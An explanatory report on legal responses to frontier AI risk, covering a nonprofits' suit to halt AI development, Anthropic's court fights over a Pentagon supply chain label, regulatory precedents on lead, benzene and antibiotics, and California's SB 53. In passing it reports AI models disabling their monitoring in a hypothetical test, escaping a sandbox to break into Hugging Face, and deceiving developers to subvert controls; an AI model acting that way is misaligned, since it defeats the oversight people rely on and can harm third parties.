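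The forecasts are much better evidence of what the companies knew. After such statements, Anthropic could hardly argue that nobody in its position could have foreseen a catastrophe. Its warning about insurance shows how large it thinks a loss could be, but not how probable. The statement in the same amended filing that Anthropic had met its threshold for faster research may help the nonprofits more, because it bears directly on recursive self-improvement and comes from a formal finding under the company's own policy.

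Google DeepMind's 145-page paper may be more useful in court than any of the executives' remarks, because it gives reasons. An expert can explain those reasons to a judge and the other side can attack them, which is hard to do with a percentage alone.

### Whether the nonprofits may sue

The nonprofits say they meet the UCL's requirement of lost money or property because they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms these AI models threaten. The Aetna decision lets an organization count that kind of spending.

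In that case, though, a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to a policy that an insurance company had already adopted. The nonprofits can make a similar argument if they spent money responding to actual hacking incidents. It is less clear that money spent preparing for a superintelligence that does not yet exist would count. They may also have to connect their spending to each of the five companies, but the four other incidents they describe at the start of the complaint involved only OpenAI and Anthropic.

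The nonprofits then need a law that the companies have broken, or a persuasive argument that the companies' practices are unfair. California's computer crime statute might cover the hacking, but no statute forbids building superintelligence. The nonprofits therefore argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on both past incidents and possible future harm. An order based on the past incidents looks easier to win, but it would be narrower, such as a requirement to isolate and monitor agents during tests.

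The presumption that helps the Attorney General in his suit against OpenAI does not apply to private groups, so the nonprofits will have to show that the harm they fear outweighs the harm a freeze would cause.

### Whether a judge should decide

By mid-November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately answer reporters. A likely defense is that legislators should decide whether to freeze a whole technology. Judge Gillmor suggested something similar in the collider case. Under a California doctrine, judges may decline to issue a UCL injunction if doing so would draw them into complex economic policy, as the California Court of Appeal explained in 2001 in a dispute over how a health insurer paid for hospital care.

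This is probably the most serious obstacle to the freeze. A legislature can hear from everyone affected, create an agency with technical staff and revise a limit that turns out to be wrong. A San Francisco judge would have to supervise five companies personally and could not bind their competitors. The companies can add that politicians have not ignored the subject, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks.

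The nonprofits can reply that the accord has no deadlines or penalties, and that Congress has passed no general limits on AI development. California's legislature also wrote the UCL broadly so that judges could deal with harmful practices that no specific law had anticipated. These are good reasons to let a judge hear the case but weaker reasons to grant the order the nonprofits want, because a legislature that lets judges stop unfair practices does not necessarily want them to decide how capable AI should become.

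State governments have asked for somewhat less. Florida wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states, which sued OpenAI in October, want to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model has human values. Florida's demand is more practical, since a judge can tell whether an outside reviewer has approved a model.

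In response to Florida, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company wanted AI policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company." The nonprofits have partly met that objection by suing five developers, but even if they won, developers in China and smaller American companies could continue.

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports on a separate lawsuit, which alleges that the companies also broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. Competitors who agree to hold back a product take a serious legal risk, even if they do it for safety. Obeying a court order would be much less risky, so an executive who wants the whole industry to slow down might partly welcome losing the nonprofits' case.

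## Anthropic's refusal of military uses and the government's response

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let one of its customers, the U.S. Defense Department, use its Claude models for two purposes, partly because it thought the models were not reliable enough. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other. Neither court decided whether the refused uses were dangerous.

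### What Anthropic refused and why

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," roughly the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits.

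In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess the military's expertise.

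Engineers could test whether Claude attacks the wrong target or gathers too much data, but not whether surveillance law is out of date. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values," so reliability was only part of its reasoning. The company relied on its own training and testing of Claude, but Lin's order quotes no error rate or test result for either use.

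Anthropic's directors could have backed the refusal on that evidence, and the business judgment rule would have protected them from stockholders who complained about the lost revenue. But the rule does not protect a company from a customer angered by a refusal, and the customer in this case was part of the federal government.

### The supply chain risk designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of sensitive government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic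 as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying some uses were beyond what the technology could "safely and reliably do." The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

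Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The only risk analysis supporting it was a four-page memo by Michael, who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote it three days after the public announcement. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued on March 9. It needed two cases because the department had used two supply chain statutes, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under one of them. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

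### The government's case

Hegseth held that the military must be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. Congress and the Constitution limit what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the officials in charge. A software supplier that adds its own limits answers only to its owners. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in a public post in late February that the department had no interest in either of the refused uses. By Parnell's account, the dispute was over who decides how the military uses the software, and the department had no plans that Anthropic needed to prevent.

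A restriction can cause trouble if the two sides read it differently, even if the military never expects to break it. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered to allow exceptions, but that the military would have to call the company in real time to get one. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that news reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

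The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a supplier that can withhold a critical technology or put conditions on its use creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage. That risk is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. But it is a much weaker reason to ban Anthropic from agencies with no military role, or to forbid a defense contractor from using Claude in its unrelated business. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors.

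### Why the two courts disagreed

On March 26, Lin granted a preliminary injunction against the measures. Lin (2026) added that the department could stop using Claude and move to other AI providers. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of managing the military's choice of AI during a war.

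On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. On September 25, the appeals court ruled against the company, two to one.

| Question | Lin, in San Francisco | Appeals court majority, in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What is a supply chain risk? | The risk that an adversary will sabotage or covertly subvert a system | The risk that anyone will manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever their motive |
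| Did the evidence show one? | No; nothing suggested that Anthropic would commit sabotage | Yes; the department had "ample support" |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it publicly | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No; the government owed it notice first | Yes; the need for speed justified notice afterward |
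| Were the refused uses dangerous? | Not decided | Not decided |

Much of the disagreement comes from the courts applying different statutes. Lin applied a 2010 law about adversaries, while the Washington court applied a broader one from 2018 and said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the older law.

The two courts disagreed about motive. According to Michael's memo, the risk had grown when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin treated this as direct evidence of retaliation, which the First Amendment forbids. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and she held that it had not proved this. The appeals court majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but thought the refusal itself had caused the exclusion.

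Lin's explanation better fits the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Both went far beyond replacing a supplier, and Hegseth dwelt on the company's "arrogance" in his announcement. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from military systems, since the department had been demanding the contract term for months.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage," and concluded that the 2018 law does not cover a supplier that openly enforces a contractual restriction. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats that worried it. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.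 Any board deciding whether to refuse a military use would then have to consider the risk of designation as well as the loss of a contract.

Anthropic still cannot supply Claude for the military systems covered by the 2018 law, directly or through contractors. Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures she reviewed but leaves the Pentagon free to drop Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not acted on the request by November 20. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since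 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court decided whether the government could force an AI company to supply a model for uses it considers unsafe.

### The danger that the judges did assess

Both courts examined evidence about harm that Anthropic might do to the military. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic's head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered in a written declaration that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. He added that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it.

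The government offered no evidence to contradict him. On March 17, Michael was still warning that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the danger from new versions. Anthropic rebutted the shutdown warning in Lin's court by showing that it had no means of causing a shutdown mid-operation. Anthropic's own prediction that Claude would fail as a weapon was never tested in a similar way.

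Disputes over new versions of Claude were harder to settle, because nobody can fully inspect an AI model. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would a piece of hardware. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and had not shown that its tests were inadequate. The appeals court majority was more worried, reasoning that the military needs up-to-date models and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains one. Its members had raised related concerns at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable," and Judge Neomi Rao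 called it "a fundamental black box."

Anthropic cited the limits of its models as a reason to keep Claude away from autonomous weapons. The government then used a similar point as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and any AI company that warns a customer about its own product should expect the customer to do the same. Anthropic's and the government's conclusions could both be right, but the government's applies to every AI supplier, and its lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than anyone else's.

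### Being allowed to refuse and being right

Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic without needing to decide whether the company was right about Claude's reliability, because the First Amendment protects speech on matters of public concern even if the speaker is mistaken. She had to find that Anthropic had joined a public debate about military AI and that the government had punished it for doing so.

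The judge also protected Anthropic's criticism more clearly than its refusal. She accepted that the department can choose its own AI supplier, so the department could lawfully have stopped buying Claude because of the two restrictions. If Anthropic had turned down the clause in private and said nothing to the press, its retaliation claim would have been much weaker.

The majority in Washington did not reject Amodei's view of the danger either, and it did not find that Claude could safely control a weapon. It said it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions," but that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks."

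Neither court had the evidence needed to prove that Anthropic was right. In a hypothetical test, Claude might pick the wrong target in 2% of simulated strikes and human crews in 3%. The department could then argue that using Claude would save lives. Anthropic could answer that simulations leave out the strange situations in which AI models do worst, or that thousands of drones running the same model might all make the same mistake at once. Realistic tests could settle some of this dispute, but the two sides would still have to agree on how many wrongful deaths are acceptable, which is a moral and political question as much as a technical one.

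Strong test results might have persuaded Hegseth, or members of Congress who could restrict autonomous weapons by law. But such results would not have changed the court's decision in Washington, because under the majority's reading a supplier can be a supply chain risk even if it is completely right about the danger.

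## How regulators justified limits on benzene, leaded petrol and antibiotics

The judges in Anthropic's two lawsuits never had to decide whether the military uses Anthropic had refused were dangerous. Judges who review a health regulator's decision find that question harder to avoid, because the companies affected usually argue that nobody has proved any harm. Courts heard that argument in cases about lead in gasoline, benzene in workplaces and antibiotics in animal feed. None of the regulators had conclusive proof of the harm they wanted to prevent, but they won the gasoline and antibiotics cases and lost only the benzene case.

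### Leaded gasoline

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 because it let engines run more efficiently. By the 1970s, cars produced about 90% of the lead in American air. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that people absorb some of it from the air. But people also got lead from food, and some children ate old lead paint, so scientists could not isolate the harm done by gasoline.

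The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." The agency concluded that lead emissions posed "a significant risk of harm," especially to city children, and in 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. Manufacturers of lead additives and gasoline sued, arguing that the EPA needed proof of actual harm. One of them, Ethyl, also argued that the harm must at least be probable.

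In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town even if the town ends up unharmed. Danger depends on probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm may count as a danger. The lack of any earlier disaster did not help the companies, because nobody had put so much lead into the air before. But Wright did not think every remote possibility counted, and he cited a ruling that had let the government give only minimal study to a nuclear reactor's worst possible accident because it was so improbable.

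No single study proved the EPA's case. The agency began with a calculation. It treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, which one man had reached in an experiment by absorbing about 60 micrograms a day. An ordinary diet supplied up to 30 of those. The EPA assumed that a typical man breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it. In parts of several large cities, each cubic meter contained 5 micrograms, so he would absorb

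20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30 micrograms a day

from the air. Together with his food, that would bring him to the warning level within a year.

Blood surveys gave mixed support. New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood, perhaps because of their diet. But within a single metropolitan area, people who breathed more lead usually had more in their blood. Two laboratory experiments that accounted for diet then found about as much absorption as the calculation had predicted.

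Wright wrote that scientific evidence is "cumulative," so several suggestive studies can justify a conclusion that none of them proves alone. Suppose a study is twice as likely to find a link if gasoline causes the harm as if it doesn't. A person who starts out undecided should think gasoline is 67% likely to be the cause after one positive result. After three, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, about 89%. This only works if the studies are independent. If all three ignored diet, that one omission could explain all three results. The laboratory experiments were so valuable to the EPA because they did not share the surveys' main weakness.

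The dissenting judges thought the evidence was far too weak and called the rule "a blind stab through a curtain of ignorance." They cited an EPA scientist's conclusion that lead in the air explained only 3% of the difference in blood lead between cities and suburbs. They also quoted an admission in an internal EPA memo that no study it discussed had directly shown lead from car exhaust harming anyone.

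Wright only had to find a rational basis for the EPA's conclusion, not decide which side had the better science. He said the court might well have upheld a decision not to restrict lead in gasoline. The EPA was therefore allowed to act on the evidence but not required to, much as a company's directors may delay a product on the basis of a careful memo but do not have to.

Later research strongly supported the EPA. Average blood lead in the United States fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the decline in leaded gasoline use. Researchers could collect that evidence only because refiners had begun to use less lead.

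### Benzene

Workers breathe benzene in refineries, rubber factories and other workplaces. By the late 1970s researchers had shown that high exposure causes leukemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit in 1978 from 10 parts per million to 1, but it had little evidence about the effects of exposure at or below 10. In a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers, three had died of leukemia, compared with an expected 0.2. Those three had apparently never been exposed to more than 2 to 9 parts per million. But they had probably worked with other dangerous chemicals, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers exposed to much more benzene.

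OSHA relied instead on its general policy for chemicals that cause cancer. The agency assumed that no level of exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as employers could manage without ruining their industries. It expected employers to spend $266 million on equipment and about $200 million on first-year operating costs to meet the benzene limit. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

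In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens wrote the Supreme Court's main opinion striking down OSHA's benzene limit. The statute authorized rules "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, and Stevens held that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk of harm. OSHA therefore had to show that exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed such a risk. Stevens found that OSHA had wrongly asked industry to prove that benzene was safe.

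Stevens gave two examples to explain what "significant" means. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant. A reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor containing benzene significant. He left OSHA to judge the risks in between and said the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket." OSHA could also make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

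OSHA may have lost a case it could have won. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is a risk of at most about one in 2,000, much closer to Stevens's one in a thousand than to his one in a billion. But OSHA rejected the estimate as too low, offered no figure of its own and never explicitly found that preventing even two deaths would justify the rule. In 1987 it imposed the same limit again, this time estimating that a working life at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers.

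Only two other justices joined all of Stevens's opinion. Justice Powell accepted the requirement of significant risk, but he did not join the part containing the "more likely than not" standard and the two examples. Justice Rehnquist voted against the limit because he thought Congress had left OSHA a choice that Congress should have made itself. Agencies and courts have nevertheless treated significant risk as the test for OSHA's health standards since then. The U.S. Supreme Court (1981) decided in a case about cotton dust that OSHA did not also have to show that the benefits of such a standard outweighed its costs.

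Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the evidence Stevens wanted might not exist. Leukemia can appear from two to more than 20 years after exposure, and few employers had measured benzene levels. Employers had only recently been required to keep exposures near 10 parts per million, so direct evidence about lower levels would not be available for a long time. Marshall thought the ruling put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers.

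He was right about direct evidence, but OSHA later managed to estimate the risk by extrapolating from workers with heavier exposure. His point about delay was stronger, because employers could legally expose workers to 10 parts per million for another seven years. A regulator worried about a first AI catastrophe would find the risk harder to estimate, because no group has already had heavier exposure.

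### Antibiotics in animal feed

European farmers used to feed small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed. According to Times Higher Education, nobody had yet proved that this use caused resistance in humans, although the World Health Organization and others had recommended ending it.

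Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued over the ban. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. The Court of First Instance (2002), now called the General Court, upheld the ban and explained when European authorities may use the precautionary principle. The principle allows them to act against a serious risk before scientists have established that the risk is real.

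*Precautionary Principle*, a note in the *German Law Journal*, recounts that under the ruling a regulator can act without "conclusive scientific evidence" of a risk, but not on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture." The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk. Experts must assess those data before the regulator acts, and their work must be excellent, independent and transparent. Politically accountable officials then decide how much risk the public should accept.

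In Pfizer's case, the EU's own committee on animal nutrition had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk. The court still let the Council disagree, provided that it explained why and had evidence of at least equal scientific quality. The Council had reports from other expert bodies and a Danish experiment in which bacteria passed resistance to one another inside live rats.

A regulator can act on an uncertain risk more easily under this approach than under the benzene ruling, because it does not have to say how probable the harm is. The approach also leaves the boundary between conjecture and adequate support rather vague. For example, the Council won with evidence that its own expert committee had found unconvincing.

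### Applying the three tests to an AI risk

Suppose a regulator wants to stop companies from giving their most capable AI agents internet access until outside engineers have approved the safeguards. It says that without this rule, there is a 2% chance that such agents will cause an attack that kills a million Americans. Its evidence is a survey of experts that produced the 2% figure, the invented test in which a model disabled its monitoring in 30 of 1,000 trials, and the real intrusion into Hugging Face. Congress has given no agency this power over AI, so suppose also that the regulator has a statute worded like the one in each case.

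| What the regulator relies on | Leaded gasoline test | Benzene test | Antibiotics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts' 2% figure alone | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| The figure, the trials and the intrusion, to show a risk of a million deaths | Probably accept | Probably reject | Probably accept, after an independent scientific assessment |
| The trials and the intrusion, to show only that agents may break into other people's computers | Accept | Probably accept | Accept, after the same assessment |

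The survey is not enough by itself because a number without reasons or data is close to what Wright called "hunches or wild guesses." With the other evidence, the regulator has several imperfect findings that support the same conclusion, and the possible harm is enormous. That would probably satisfy the test from the gasoline case, as long as the regulator explained how an agent that escapes monitoring could then kill people.

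The benzene test is harder to meet because the trials do not show how often disabled monitoring would lead to a deadly attack. If the regulator replied that developers had never proved their agents safe, it would repeat OSHA's mistake.

The two sides would also disagree about how to measure the risk. A 2% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 20,000 lives, far more than two deaths every six years. But with about 340 million people in the country, the average American's chance of dying would be about one in 17,000, well below Stevens's one in a thousand. He was writing about workers who get sick one at a time and gave no rule for a disaster that might kill a million people or none.

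The regulator would do better to make the more modest claim about break-ins, which have already happened. The same safeguards might also prevent the catastrophe, and nobody would have to agree on its probability. But a very expensive safeguard would be harder to defend this way, and the strategy would not work for a danger that causes no smaller accidents first.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court made it harder for American agencies to read old statutes broadly. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. The Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best.

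Wright said that the EPA's reading of "will endanger" deserved "great deference." A manufacturer today would attack that part of his opinion, but probably without changing the result, because Wright also concluded that the reading was correct. Congress removed most of the doubt in 1977 by rewriting the provision to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The benzene ruling is even less vulnerable to an attack on deference, because Stevens rejected the agency's reading.

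The Court accepted that Congress can deliberately leave a decision to an agency, for example by telling it to issue "appropriate" rules. Judges still defer to agencies on scientific facts, so for AI the ruling mainly affects whether an agency has any power to regulate it. An agency that tried to limit AI training under an old product safety law could lose despite excellent evidence of danger, because the law did not cover training. Congress could avoid this by passing a new statute that names the danger and the required level of risk, as some states have begun to do by defining catastrophic AI risk.

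### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Legislators deciding whether to pass such a statute face what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma." An international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the report's second edition in February 2026. The dilemma arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments may commit to measures that do not work if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for conclusive evidence.

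*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors, responds to this kind of uncertainty by arguing that policymakers should hold risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting "highly committal" policies. It calls for researchers to classify the risks, measure how much AI adds to each, and work out in advance which policies would suit which conditions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a similar position that year when he vetoed an AI safety bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science."

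Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. For example, Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on a new kind of disaster until it happens. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited such gaps for decades by calling for more research.

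Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is procedural. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce information. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents, having outsiders assess risks, and protecting whistleblowers.

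They also criticize Bommasani's group for not disclosing that five of the 17 authors had ties to AI companies or other technology businesses. Readers should have known that, but it does not make the argument wrong.

The two groups disagree less than their argument suggests. Bommasani's high standard applied only to highly committal policies. His group also supported incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that its proposal gave regulators no particular role in either. A revised version of the proposal, published by 20 authors in *Science* in 2025, says that policy should help produce evidence as well as follow it.

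In the benzene case, Stevens had similarly suggested that OSHA could set a limit it was able to justify and also require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less benzene than that. If the limit turned out to be too high, the results would give the agency good evidence for lowering it.

Events since early 2025 have strengthened the case for rules of this kind. In late 2024 the investor Martin Casado complained, fairly, that discussion of AI's added risks relied mostly on "research questions and hypotheticals." His complaint no longer applies to hacking by AI agents, though it still largely applies to mass-casualty attacks. The best evidence often remains inside the companies, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study showed.

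Casper and colleagues are too quick to dismiss the drawbacks. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible," which may be true of registering a model. But an outside assessment that a company must finish before release could delay a useful product for months, and a badly done one could make a dangerous model look safe.

Process rules also leave the hardest decision to the regulator, who would still have to decide how many failures are too many, even with complete test records.

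## AI laws that require companies to write down their risks

California's frontier AI law mostly lets companies decide how much risk is too much. It requires the largest developers to assess the catastrophic risks from their models, publish a plan for managing them and follow that plan. The state can penalize a company that breaks its plan without having to prove that any model is dangerous.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It replaced a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The earlier bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because companies have to produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. However, the law relies more on trust than on verification,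 since it does not require anyone outside the company to check the company's work.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

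- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These numbers measure the size of the harm, not its probability. The hypothetical 2% chance of a $500 billion loss would almost certainly be "material," but a one-in-a-million chance might not be. The developer is the first to judge whether a risk is material.

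The main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and how it manages risks from using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

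SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk. A company could announce that it will release models with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, release one, and comply fully with the statute, though it might still lose a negligence suit.

Companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer has used it, as OpenAI's research model did in July 2026. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

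A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted documents for five years, so an investigator may be able to get them later.

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the law's main duties.

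### What a whistleblower has to believe

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. It does not mention journalists. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

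An employee can meet this standard even if she turns out to be wrong. But a general fear of advanced AI would not be specific enough, and neither would most of the complaints about Sam Altman's honesty that OpenAI's directors heard in 2023. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test it promised in its framework has an easier case, because she can report the violation without judging how dangerous the model is.

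If the company punishes a whistleblower, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even without the report. She can also get an early court order by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules, which is far easier than meeting the federal test for a preliminary injunction.

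SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed the group. The definition of a covered employee does not mention contractors. Other employees can still rely on an older California law if they report a violation of SB 53, but they have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law.

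The largest developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously. They must share those concerns with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the employee has accused. At Boeing, some managers' safety concerns never reached the board. Directors of a large AI company in California will find it harder to claim they weren't told, and a report that reaches them may count as a red flag in a stockholder suit.

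### Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told state legislators that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold," Mission Local reported. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident clearly did not apply. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing on that scale had happened.

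The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not require an injury. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* omits this category from its summary and reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only a test "designed to elicit this behavior," meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

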